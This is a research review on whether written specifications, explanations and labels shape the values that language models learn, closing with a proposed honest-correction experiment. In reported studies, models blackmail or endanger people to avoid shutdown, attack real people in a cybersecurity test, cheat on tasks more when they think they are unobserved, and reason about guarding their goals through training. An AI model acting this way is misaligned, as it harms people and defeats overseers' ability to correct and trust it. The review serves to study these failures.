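### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

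Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add one stage between pretraining and fine-tuning:

1. The developer writes a specification that describes the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
2. A language model writes a large and varied set of documents discussing the specification.
3. The base model trains on these documents in the same way as it trained on ordinary text.
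4. The model then learns from example conversations that show the intended behaviour.

The researchers tested whether the documents affect what a model learns from the examples by using statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable things, valuing American things, or taste alone. One specification explained them by affordability and the other by American culture. The researchers trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

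The first model then preferred cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Both results are averages over four random seeds. Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not on the cheese conversations, showed the intended value less strongly.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this experiment as closely as they could on six base models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the cheese conversations taught, or simply taught the value by themselves. They therefore calculated

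extra effect = (documents and cheese − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

where each term is how often a model expressed the value. If documents raise pro-affordability answers by 15 points in models with cheese training and by 5 points in models without it, the extra effect is 10 points.

| Base model | Extra effect, affordability | Extra effect, America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4 | +16 |
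| Gemma | +12 | +4 |
| OLMo | −1 | +9 |
| Qwen | −3 | +2 |
| Mistral Nemo | +20 | +1 |
| Granite | +8 | +6 |

Six of the twelve effects are clearly positive, Gemma's effect for America is borderline, and the other five are indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They used one seed for each model, so chance could explain some of the variation. In three of the models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them. A developer might be satisfied with that, but the model would then be learning the value directly from the text, and the examples would add little.

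### Explanations in a harder test

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem called agentic misalignment. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking information or putting an employee in danger. The specification discussed why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were short exchanges with a user, without tools.

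| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5 | Harmful actions, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Both models had 32 billion parameters, and the rates again come from four seeds. With the documents, Qwen2.5 also did about as well as it did with 40 times as many examples and no documents. But for Qwen3, the advantage disappeared at the largest amounts of data, when examples with written-out reasoning brought harmful actions close to zero without any documents. These scaling results come from a single seed.

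The researchers then compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons for each rule, and a third split each rule into many narrower ones to match the length of the explained version. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour. They differed more in how often a model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with the detailed rules and 2 percent with the explanations.

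A developer who wants a model to correct errors honestly could explain that people make decisions based on the figures they are given, or list dozens of situations in which the model should speak up. Either would probably help, and the explanation might make the model less likely to treat "be kind to users" as permission to leave an error uncorrected.

### Training on a constitution

Anthropic studied the same problem because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to a gap in the training data. Most of the data meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF data from chats, with no examples of a model using tools. In the unfamiliar situation, the models apparently fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including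 stories about badly behaved AI.

They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like the test, keeping only responses in which the model behaved well. The table shows the average rate of bad behaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the test | 30 million | 15% |
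| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasons in the responses | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it. These conversations resemble the test much less than the other data does, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies. Training on situations close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment that the researchers had kept separate, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near-copies of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in less familiar situations much more often than later models.

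Kutasov and colleagues also tried using the preference model from Claude's RLHF to choose the training responses. This worked even worse than the simple filter that produced the 15 percent result. They suspect that the preference model was bad at identifying good behaviour in these situations. The model had evidently not learned the written value well enough from comparisons to apply it in an unfamiliar setting.

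To make the advice data, the researchers divided the constitution into sections, had Claude write a dilemma and draft a reply for each, and then had it rewrite each reply with the relevant section in view. The rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent without the final rewrite and 1 percent with it. But the rewrite changed the replies themselves, so this result doesn't compare identical examples with different explanations. The cheese experiment better isolates the effect of the explanatory text, although it is much less relevant to how anyone would want a model to behave.

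In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

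### Choosing traits for Gemini

Google DeepMind adapted these methods to give Gemini 3 Flash a short list of positive traits. Researchers trained the model on documents describing Gemini as having the traits, then on conversations that demonstrated them. Training on the conversations worked well, even in tests very unlike the training data, such as long exchanges with a user who describes increasingly severe delusions. The documents were harder to use. The team worked with them for many weeks without a positive result, and training on them often damaged the model's other abilities.

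This project also included a rare test of training on comparisons. For each prompt, the researchers generated one response with the trait described in the model's instructions and one without it, and labelled the first as preferred. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected responses extremely unlikely instead of making the preferred ones more likely. A modified version that limits this effect sometimes did slightly better than imitation, but it was harder to keep stable, and the researchers decided it was not worth the trouble. For their purposes, at least, replacing demonstrations with comparisons did not give a much more faithful result.

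A model can learn a different value from the one its developer intended, even when the developer has a clear trait in mind. In an early failure, the team tried to teach "appropriate agency" by writing conversations in which the model asks for clarification when a request is vague. The finished model asked for clarification all the time, even when a user asked what 1 + 1 is. Each example was reasonable, but together they were also consistent with "always ask first".

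### What a stated reason adds

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the effect of reasons on a behaviour simple enough to measure exactly. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, then asked questions about other subjects. With the examples alone, it boxed 10.3 percent of its answers. When every training response also began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5 percent.

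However, an irrelevant sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set of problems raised the rate to 62.5 percent. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates as low as 21.5 percent, and the researchers do not know why any of them helped. The content of the reason clearly mattered, but without the irrelevant sentences as a control, the whole increase would have seemed to come from that content. All the main results are averages over three seeds.

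The model also learned to write the sentence about boxing before its answers and then tended to do what it had just written, which is a much simpler process than understanding a principle. A second experiment came closer to teaching a value. The researchers trained another small Qwen model on advice that took animal suffering into account. In one version, the responses explained this concern, and in another they made the same recommendations for unrelated reasons. The model trained on the explained version showed more concern for animals in new situations, and it still answered programming questions normally.

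### When an instruction changes the lesson

Inoculation prompting also changes what a model learns from fixed responses, but in the opposite direction. During training, the developer adds an instruction to produce an unwanted behaviour and removes the instruction afterwards.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When they used the same answers but added a line to the training prompts saying that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered in English and often in capitals. When the line said instead that the model always capitalises, it answered in Spanish with normal letters. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so training doesn't have to change as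 much about how the model behaves without the instruction.

Another paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), applies the technique to sycophancy. In their data, a user proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the model praises the user and confirms it. The user is always right, unlike in the savings example, where every user was wrong. The data therefore fits both "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user". After ordinary training, a small Gemma model often confirmed wrong solutions too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made this less common. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. The results are averages over at least five seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

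The technique may be less repeatable with reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also tries to inoculate models through documents. Instruction-following improved steadily in every run, but misalignment varied so much between runs that the average was a poor summary.

These results suggest that if a developer puts a written value into the prompt during training, the model could learn to correct users only when that text is present. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by including instructions about ethics when Claude generated responses, then removing them before training on those responses, so the model had to learn to behave that way without being told.

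### Good examples in the wrong place

Even examples that everyone approves of can teach a model something harmful. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs about subjects such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. They then asked the models about people, for example in the workplace. Fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent, depending on the model.

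The researchers found the same problem with privacy. Models that learned to recommend keeping and sharing research data became more likely to recommend keeping and sharing app users' personal data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent. Scores on general alignment tests barely changed, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help with privacy, but 50 good examples about personal data brought the rate back to its starting level. A short instruction to pay attention to context, given when the model answered, reduced the privacy problem by at most 6 points and sometimes made the other problems worse. Bakman and colleagues did not test midtraining on documents that explain where the behaviour is appropriate, which would have been useful.

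Honest correction is also appropriate only in some situations. A model that learned from thousands of financial conversations to point out every error might also correct a grieving user who misremembers the year a pet was born. Checking the financial examples one by one would not reveal this problem, because none of them would be wrong.

### How 164 examples outweighed the documents

The evidence so far indicates that text can influence which of several rival values a model learns, and that examples that fit several values do not by themselves determine which one it learns. Baines and colleagues tested to what extent text still has this influence when the examples are not perfectly ambiguous.

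The researchers invented a shipping world in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents described a charter that favours qualified crews with the least recent work, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on about 190 million tokens that included one of these sets or only unrelated text, and then on 8,192 example assignments. In the ambiguous examples, the same crew satisfies both rules. In two further versions, the researchers replaced 164 examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the rules lead to different choices.

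The table shows how often the finished model followed the charter in new cases where following it costs more.

| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About the cheapest crew | 5% | 0% | 38% |

With ambiguous examples, the choice of documents made a difference of 85 points, which is the strongest evidence that text can select a value. But 164 examples favouring the cheapest crew were enough to make the charter-trained model stop following the charter in most cases.

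The paper's main text also describes a full reversal in the other direction, but its detailed results do not support that. After 164 examples favouring the charter, the model trained on documents about cheap crews still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's choice (46 percent versus 38 percent), so the documents still mattered a great deal. Each figure comes from one training run.

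The documents also gave some protection in a repeat of the agentic misalignment experiment. When 2 percent of the examples contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31 percent of the time with the documents and 65 percent without them. When 20 percent of the examples did, the model with the documents took harmful actions as often as one with no alignment training.

The second conclusion therefore needs a condition, because examples leave a value undetermined only where they don't distinguish it from the alternatives. When every example showed the charter taking priority over a cheaper crew, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 98 percent of new cases after unrelated documents and in 92 percent after documents about cheap crews. But these examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents made the largest difference on the other two, where the model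 followed the charter 19 percent of the time after unrelated documents and still only 53 percent after documents about the charter.

This is evidence against the hope that a good constitution will make up for careless labels. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers on about 37 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs they checked, far more than 2 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because much of that disagreement was probably noise, whereas the 164 examples all favoured the same rival. Consistent bias is fairly common in real training, though. In the GPT-4o case, a written rule against sycophancy did not outweigh users' clicks.

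### Reciting a value and acting on it

After training on the 164 contrary examples, the charter-trained model made different choices, but it still described the rules accurately when asked how it would choose a crew. It also said about as often as before that it preferred following rules to making money. Baines and colleagues trained another model using reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning, and that model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.

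Google DeepMind observed a similar gap in early versions of Gemini, which could name the intended traits when asked about important values but did not reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found a subtler gap in Claude. A model's answers about its values differed depending on whether they asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. Training on replies that followed the constitution did not close this gap, which remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

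They also found that knowledge and behaviour were connected: their experimental models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less. This is evidence against pure memorisation, but the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and more training could have improved both scores separately. Knowing a value probably makes it easier to learn, since later examples can build on it, but the charter experiment shows that knowing it is not enough.

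Later training can also weaken a value. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues had trained against agentic misalignment and trained them further on ordinary, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the model originally trained only on examples lost 88 percent of its improvement, compared with 39 percent for the one also trained on documents. The comparison used one run per model.

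OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AI systems behaving well, and another copy on their documents about AI systems behaving badly. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming, without any safety training. The copies still differed on questions close to the documents. They scored about the same on most tests of conversation, including compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, and their average scores on tests of more independent work did not differ significantly. The researchers ran each condition only once.

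This conflicts less with Anthropic's results than it may seem to. OpenAI's documents described what fictional systems did rather than explaining a particular specification, and its reinforcement learning did not reward good conduct. Anthropic combined its documents with further training toward the same constitution. The effects of documents may last better when later training supports them, but nobody has compared the two kinds of document under the same later training.

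A test of whether a model holds a written value should therefore give acting on that value a downside. Baines and colleagues did this by raising the price of the crew that the charter required. The model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew at about the same rate, while the one trained with 164 contrary examples chose it less often as the price rose. If the value is correcting users honestly, the downside is displeasing them, so the test has to continue after the user pushes back.

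## An experiment that could settle the question

Each experiment so far changed only one or two parts of the process. An experiment that starts from a written text and varies every later step could show how much of a model's behaviour comes from the text. Honest correction is a convenient value to test because anyone can check whether the figures in a savings letter are right.

### Three texts and twelve teams

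The researchers write three one-page texts in the same style to guide labellers. The first describes honest correction, which means preferring replies that point out a user's mistake, even when the correction is unwelcome, and that confirm what the user has right. The second describes the opposite, which means preferring replies that keep the user satisfied and leave mistakes uncorrected. The third describes the rival value "sound critical", which means preferring whichever reply finds more fault.

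The researchers randomly assign sixty labellers to twelve teams of five, with four teams for each text. The teams don't talk to each other and all judge the same 5,000 pairs of replies, so two teams with the same text differ only in their people. In half of the conversations, the user is mistaken. In the other half, the user is right and one of the two replies invents a fault. The researchers match the replies in each pair for length and warmth, so that labels about honesty don't also teach the model to write more. Each base model writes an equal share of the replies, so none trains mostly on its own replies.

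In a fourth arm, which uses shuffled labels, the researchers copy the four honest-correction datasets and choose the preferred reply in each pair by a coin toss. Mao and colleagues found that coin-toss rewards could change a model's arithmetic a great deal, so this arm tests what training on these replies does when the labels carry no information.

The researchers then train 16 models on each of the 16 datasets, one for each combination of four base models, two methods (PPO and DPO) and two seeds. This gives 64 models in each arm and 256 in total. PPO and DPO are a good pair because, with ideal training, both would reach the same result. Both use the same β, and the researchers choose the learning rates beforehand on an unrelated value, such as politeness. This avoids the unequal settings that made Bhatia and colleagues' comparison hard to interpret. All the base models first get the same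 supervised fine-tuning, on examples that contain no mistaken users.

The models never see the texts, so a text can influence them only through the labels. To find out where a value gets lost, the people who wrote each text also label 300 of the pairs. If a team's labels don't match the writers' labels, the value was lost before any training. If the team's labels match but the reward model's scores don't, it was lost after the labeling.

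### Test conversations that separate the values

The test needs conversations in which each value leads to a different pattern of replies. Three kinds of conversation are enough to distinguish honest correction from going along with the user, sounding critical and fixing arithmetic.

| The user believes that | Honest correction | Going along | Sound critical | Fix arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
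| 5 percent a year doubles savings in ten years | Corrects | Agrees | Objects | Corrects |
| 5 percent a year adds about 63 percent in ten years | Confirms | Agrees | Objects | Confirms |
| The doctor's leaflet gives advice that it does not contain | Corrects | Agrees | Objects | Agrees |

The researchers keep whole subjects, such as medicine, out of the training data and use them only in the test. In some conversations, the user pushes back after the model's first reply.

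A simple score is the share of mistaken users the model objects to, minus the share of correct users it objects to. A model that objects to 85 percent of mistaken users and 10 percent of correct ones scores 0.75. A model that always objects and one that never objects both score 0, so the researchers should report both shares as well as the difference. With 150 conversations of each kind, a score near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04 from chance alone.

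### Dividing the variance

Suppose the scores vary for five independent reasons, each with the standard deviation shown here. Because the reasons are independent, we can add their variances (the squares of the standard deviations), but not the standard deviations themselves.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 66% |
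| Base model | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 17% |
| Training method | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 11% |
| Random seed | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 4% |
| Measurement | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 3% |

The total is 0.0605, and 0.0400 divided by 0.0605 is about 66 percent. Average scores of 0.58 for honest correction, 0.25 for the opposed text and 0.22 for "sound critical" would produce a standard deviation of 0.20 for the text. (The shuffled arm stays out of this calculation because no text stands behind its labels.)

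The estimates come from comparing models that differ in only one respect. If two runs that differ only in seed score 0.61 and 0.55, half of the squared difference is 0.0018. Averaging this figure over all such pairs estimates the combined variance from seed and measurement, which is 0.0041 in the example. Testing every model on a second set of conversations and repeating the calculation with each model's two scores gives the variance from measurement alone, 0.0016, which leaves 0.0025 for the seed. The other figures come from applying the same reasoning to the averages of larger groups of runs.

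The example leaves out the labelling teams. If differences between teams given the same text added a standard deviation of 0.10, the text's share of the variance would fall to 57 percent. The share also depends on which texts the researchers choose, because two nearly identical texts would account for almost none of the variance, however well the process worked. Even a large share doesn't show that each text produced the behaviour it described, because the share would be the same if the honest-correction and opposed texts had each produced the other's behaviour.

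The effect of a text may also depend on the base model. If a text changes Llama's behaviour greatly and Qwen's hardly at all, an average over the two would be misleading. How much the effects differ also depends on the scale used to measure them. In the earlier savings example, ideal training raised both models' log-odds by exactly 2, which took one model from 1 to 7 percent and the other from 50 to 88 percent. Equal changes in log-odds would support the theory behind RLHF, but a developer who has to release one of the models would care more about the difference between 7 and 88 percent.

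### How many runs a claim needs

If a process fails at a rate of p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A process that fails 63 percent of the time would still succeed in three runs out of three in 1 case out of 20, so three successes only rule out failure rates above 63 percent at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5 percent takes 59 successes without a failure, so each arm has 64 runs.

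The 64 runs support a claim about these four base models, teams and methods. They are much weaker evidence about base models in general, because they include only four. Even if all four succeed, the process could still fail on up to 53 percent of other base models. The estimate of how much base models vary is also weak. With four models and normally distributed effects, a measured standard deviation of 0.10 is compatible with a true one from 0.06 to 0.37. With ten models, the range narrows to 0.07 to 0.18. Researchers with money left over should therefore add more base models before they add more seeds.

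### What each result would mean

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recommends that people who test the values of language models adopt preregistration from the social sciences, which means publishing their plans before they see any results. The plan for this experiment has to include a standard for judging a single run. A reasonable one is that the model objects to at least 80 percent of mistaken users and at most 15 percent of correct ones, both in subjects it trained on and in new ones.

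| Conclusion | Results that would justify it |
|---|---|
| The mapping is stable | All 64 honest-correction runs meet the standard, and models trained from the other two texts behave as those texts describe |
| The mapping is not stable | At least 7 of the 64 runs fail, and their scores have a standard deviation above 0.10 |
| The process is repeatable but unfaithful | At least 7 runs fail, but the scores have a standard deviation below 0.10 |

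Seven failures are enough because a process with a 5 percent failure rate would produce at least seven only about 4 percent of the time. The result would be repeatable but unfaithful if, for example, all 64 models objected to about 95 percent of mistaken users and 60 percent of correct ones. It would also be unfaithful if the honest-correction and opposed texts led to the same behaviour every time, since that behaviour could not have come from the content of the texts.

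The process in the variance example would not pass, even though the text accounts for 66 percent of its variance. A model must score at least 0.65 to meet the standard. The honest-correction runs average 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.14 from the other sources of variation, so more than half would fail.

Between one and six failures would leave the question open. This could easily happen, since a process that fails only 2 percent of the time has just a 27 percent chance of completing 64 runs without a failure. If exactly one run fails, the plan could add 29 more, because one failure in 93 runs also rules out a failure rate above 5 percent. But this second chance raises the risk of accepting a process that really fails 5 percent of the time from about 4 percent to about 7 percent, so the plan should state that risk or require more runs.

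Measurement error can also produce false failures. A model that truly objects to 85 percent of mistaken users would fall below 80 percent in about 1 of every 30 tests with 150 such conversations. Among 64 such models, about two would fail by chance. With 600 conversations this would almost never happen, so deciding whether a run has passed requires the longer test.

### Asking outsiders to match models to texts

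The people who design a test know which behaviour they are looking for and may write conversations that make it easy to find. A blind test checks for this. Outsiders receive 16 trained models in random order, without the test conversations. They question each model as they like and write down what they think it values. They then see the three texts for the first time and match each model to one of them or to the shuffled labels.

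Someone guessing at random would get 4 of the 16 right on average, and would get 8 or more right less than 3 percent of the time. The pattern of mistakes matters as much as the total. If outsiders recognise every model trained on the opposed text but can't tell honest correction from "sound critical", that shows the labels made the models willing to object, but not that the models object for the right reason.

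Other outsiders could examine the models internally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an AI agent that tries to identify what a model was fine-tuned for. The agent compares the model's internal activity on the first few tokens of unrelated text before and after fine-tuning. On 33 fine-tuned models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

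That success partly reflects how narrow the training was. The paper warns that such models carry unrealistically clear traces. It reports that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them, though in some cases the model then learned its intended lesson less well. In the honest-correction experiment, all four arms train on the same conversations, so traces of savings plans would not help tell the arms apart. If an agent could still match models to texts, it would have found something that came from the labels. If it succeeded where people who only chatted with the models failed, the text would have affected the models without noticeably changing how they treat users.

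### Making the measurement reliable

Khan and colleagues showed how easily the effect of a question's format can be mistaken for a value. They gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions with answers on a four-point scale, then reversed the scale or asked for the words of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers of 15 countries.

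They also asked models to choose between job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, and changing the number of points on the rating scale did so on five.

Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns an earlier claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries on a scale without a neutral option, and it ranked them unequally. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time. They conclude that the apparent preference came largely from the format. However, "no preference" is also the safest answer to an offensive question. A model could learn to give it whether or not its other decisions favour some countries, so neither version of the question shows how GPT-4o would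 act.

Researchers can test honest correction by reading what the model writes to a user, so they don't need a rating scale. This also avoids the problem in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where models may have learned option numbers. But the form of the conversation can still matter, so each mistake should appear in several forms, such as a letter, a table and a hurried message. If honest-correction models beat the others only in letters, the result doesn't show that they learned to correct mistakes honestly in general. Khan and colleagues also found that results from a few cultural dimensions predicted the pattern across all six little better than chance, for people as well as models, so a good score on correcting mistakes in savings plans is weak evidence that a model will correct mistakes about medicine.

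Someone also has to decide whether a reply counts as an objection. If a grader gets this wrong 5 percent of the time in both directions, every score shrinks by a tenth, so a true score of 0.75 becomes 0.675. This error affects all arms equally. A grader that misses politely worded objections is worse, because some base models are more polite than others, and a difference in tone would look like a difference in honesty. Human graders who don't know which model wrote a reply should check a sample from every base model.

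Repeated testing shows whether a measurement is precise enough for its purpose. In the variance example, measurement error accounts for only 3 percent of the total variance, so the test is very good at telling models apart overall. It is much worse at telling seeds apart, because among runs that differ only in seed, real differences account for 0.0025 of a variance of 0.0041, or 61 percent. Four times as many conversations would halve the standard error of the measurement and raise this share to 86 percent.

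### Looking for the value inside the model

An internal measure could help if a model's replies can't be trusted. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) studied one in Qwen3-8B. The researchers used 300 synthetic conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. In paragraphs from just after the model had worked out the rule, they averaged its internal activity before and after the word or mark that satisfied the rule, then subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average. They call the resulting direction in the model's activity the value axis.

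"Value" here means, as in reinforcement learning, an estimate of how likely the current approach is to succeed. When the researchers increased the model's activity along the axis, it corrected itself less often in math problems and wrote fewer comments in its code. Decreasing the activity had the opposite effects.

The same study used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over the other words in a list. The share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest activity along the axis rose from 21 percent, about chance, to 36.2 percent after training. In ordinary sentences, activity on the preferred word rose about 25 times as much as on control words. Ten more copies learned to avoid a word, and the share of trials in which that word had the lowest activity rose from 21.9 to 27.3 percent.

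The preference training therefore had an effect that nobody had directly trained for. It also made the models explain their code less when asked to use their preferred word in variable names, as if they were more confident in the code. But another word still ranked highest on the axis in almost two-thirds of trials, so a single trial would be a poor way to find out what a model prefers. Jiang and colleagues also found that raising a word's activity in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often. They think the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own actions rather than how desirable it finds the word.

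To test for honest correction, the researchers could check whether activity along the axis is higher after a model corrects a user than after it flatters one, and whether the difference depends on the text. They would have to construct a separate axis for each base model. A positive result would be useful but inconclusive evidence, because a model can be confident that a correction will earn approval without caring whether the user knows the truth.

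The design of the word study is perhaps more useful than the axis. The study used one recipe to train 50 models toward different targets, so each model's target served as a control for the others. Few studies of values have done this with so many models.

### Cost and model size

Running 256 training runs would be too expensive with the largest models, but researchers have already done experiments of this size with small ones. Liu and colleagues tested 297 trained versions of Llama, and the developers of Beam compared their predictions with 318 runs. The labelling requires 60,000 judgements, less than half the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and would take 2,000 hours at two minutes per judgement.

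A much smaller pilot could assign two teams to honest correction and two to the opposed text. With one base model, DPO and three seeds per team, it would need only 12 runs. If the two texts don't lead to clearly different models in the pilot, there is little reason to run the full experiment.

It is harder to know whether results from small models hold for large ones. The conflicting results on truthfulness after training on HH-RLHF may be one case where they don't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of its safety case, the possibility that a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale.

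The researchers could also vary model size. They would train several sizes from one model family, publish a prediction for the next size up, and then train that model. A few runs with a large model can show that a prediction was wrong, but not that the process is reliable, since three successes would again be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 percent. If the small models all correct users and three large ones in a row do not, the trend did not hold at the larger size, and the researchers have learned this from three expensive runs instead of 64.

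### Models that recognise a test

Newer models often detect when someone is testing them. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during its behavioural audits. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

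Models that behave differently when they suspect a test could bias the honest-correction experiment in either direction. If models trained on the opposed text corrected users only when they suspected a test, the texts would seem to matter less than they do. The training process would look more faithful to the text than it is if the honest-correction models behaved better in tests than elsewhere.

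A paired test can measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes adding one line to the start of a task that is easy to cheat on, identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent of attempts, but by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative and comes from one task, but the method would transfer easily. The researchers would give every model the same conversations with and without such a line and check whether the change in score differs between the texts.

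A model that classifies both versions as likely tests would show no change between them, so a null result doesn't prove that it behaves the same way in real use. Some of the conversations should therefore come from users who made real mistakes and agreed to share their chats.

Bad behaviour still counts against a model that suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack uninvolved real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the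 model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same standard, a model that flatters a mistaken user has failed, whatever it believed about the conversation. Correcting the user is weaker evidence if the model suspects a test, because it may only have wanted to pass.

### Models that reason about their own training

A more basic problem is that the experiment assumes training on comparisons changes the model's values, but a model could also give the preferred replies during training to keep the values it already has. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without being prompted, that its actions may be reinforced and so shape later models. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect other goals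 equally well. Anthropic has also begun to test for this, with an evaluation of "goal-guarding" in the system card for Mythos 5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Using both PPO and DPO could help detect strategic behaviour. A model writes nothing during DPO, so it can choose its replies strategically only during PPO. If the two methods led to the same behaviour in small models but different behaviour in models capable of strategic reasoning, strategic behaviour would be one of many possible causes.

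Højmark and Newman advise looking for this reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model. The researchers could save copies of each model during training and search the replies it wrote during PPO for any mention of training or future versions. The search works only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and that may become less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. Small open models are probably less affected by these problems, so they are the best place to run the experiment first, but a clean result from them would not rule out strategic behaviour in the most capable models.
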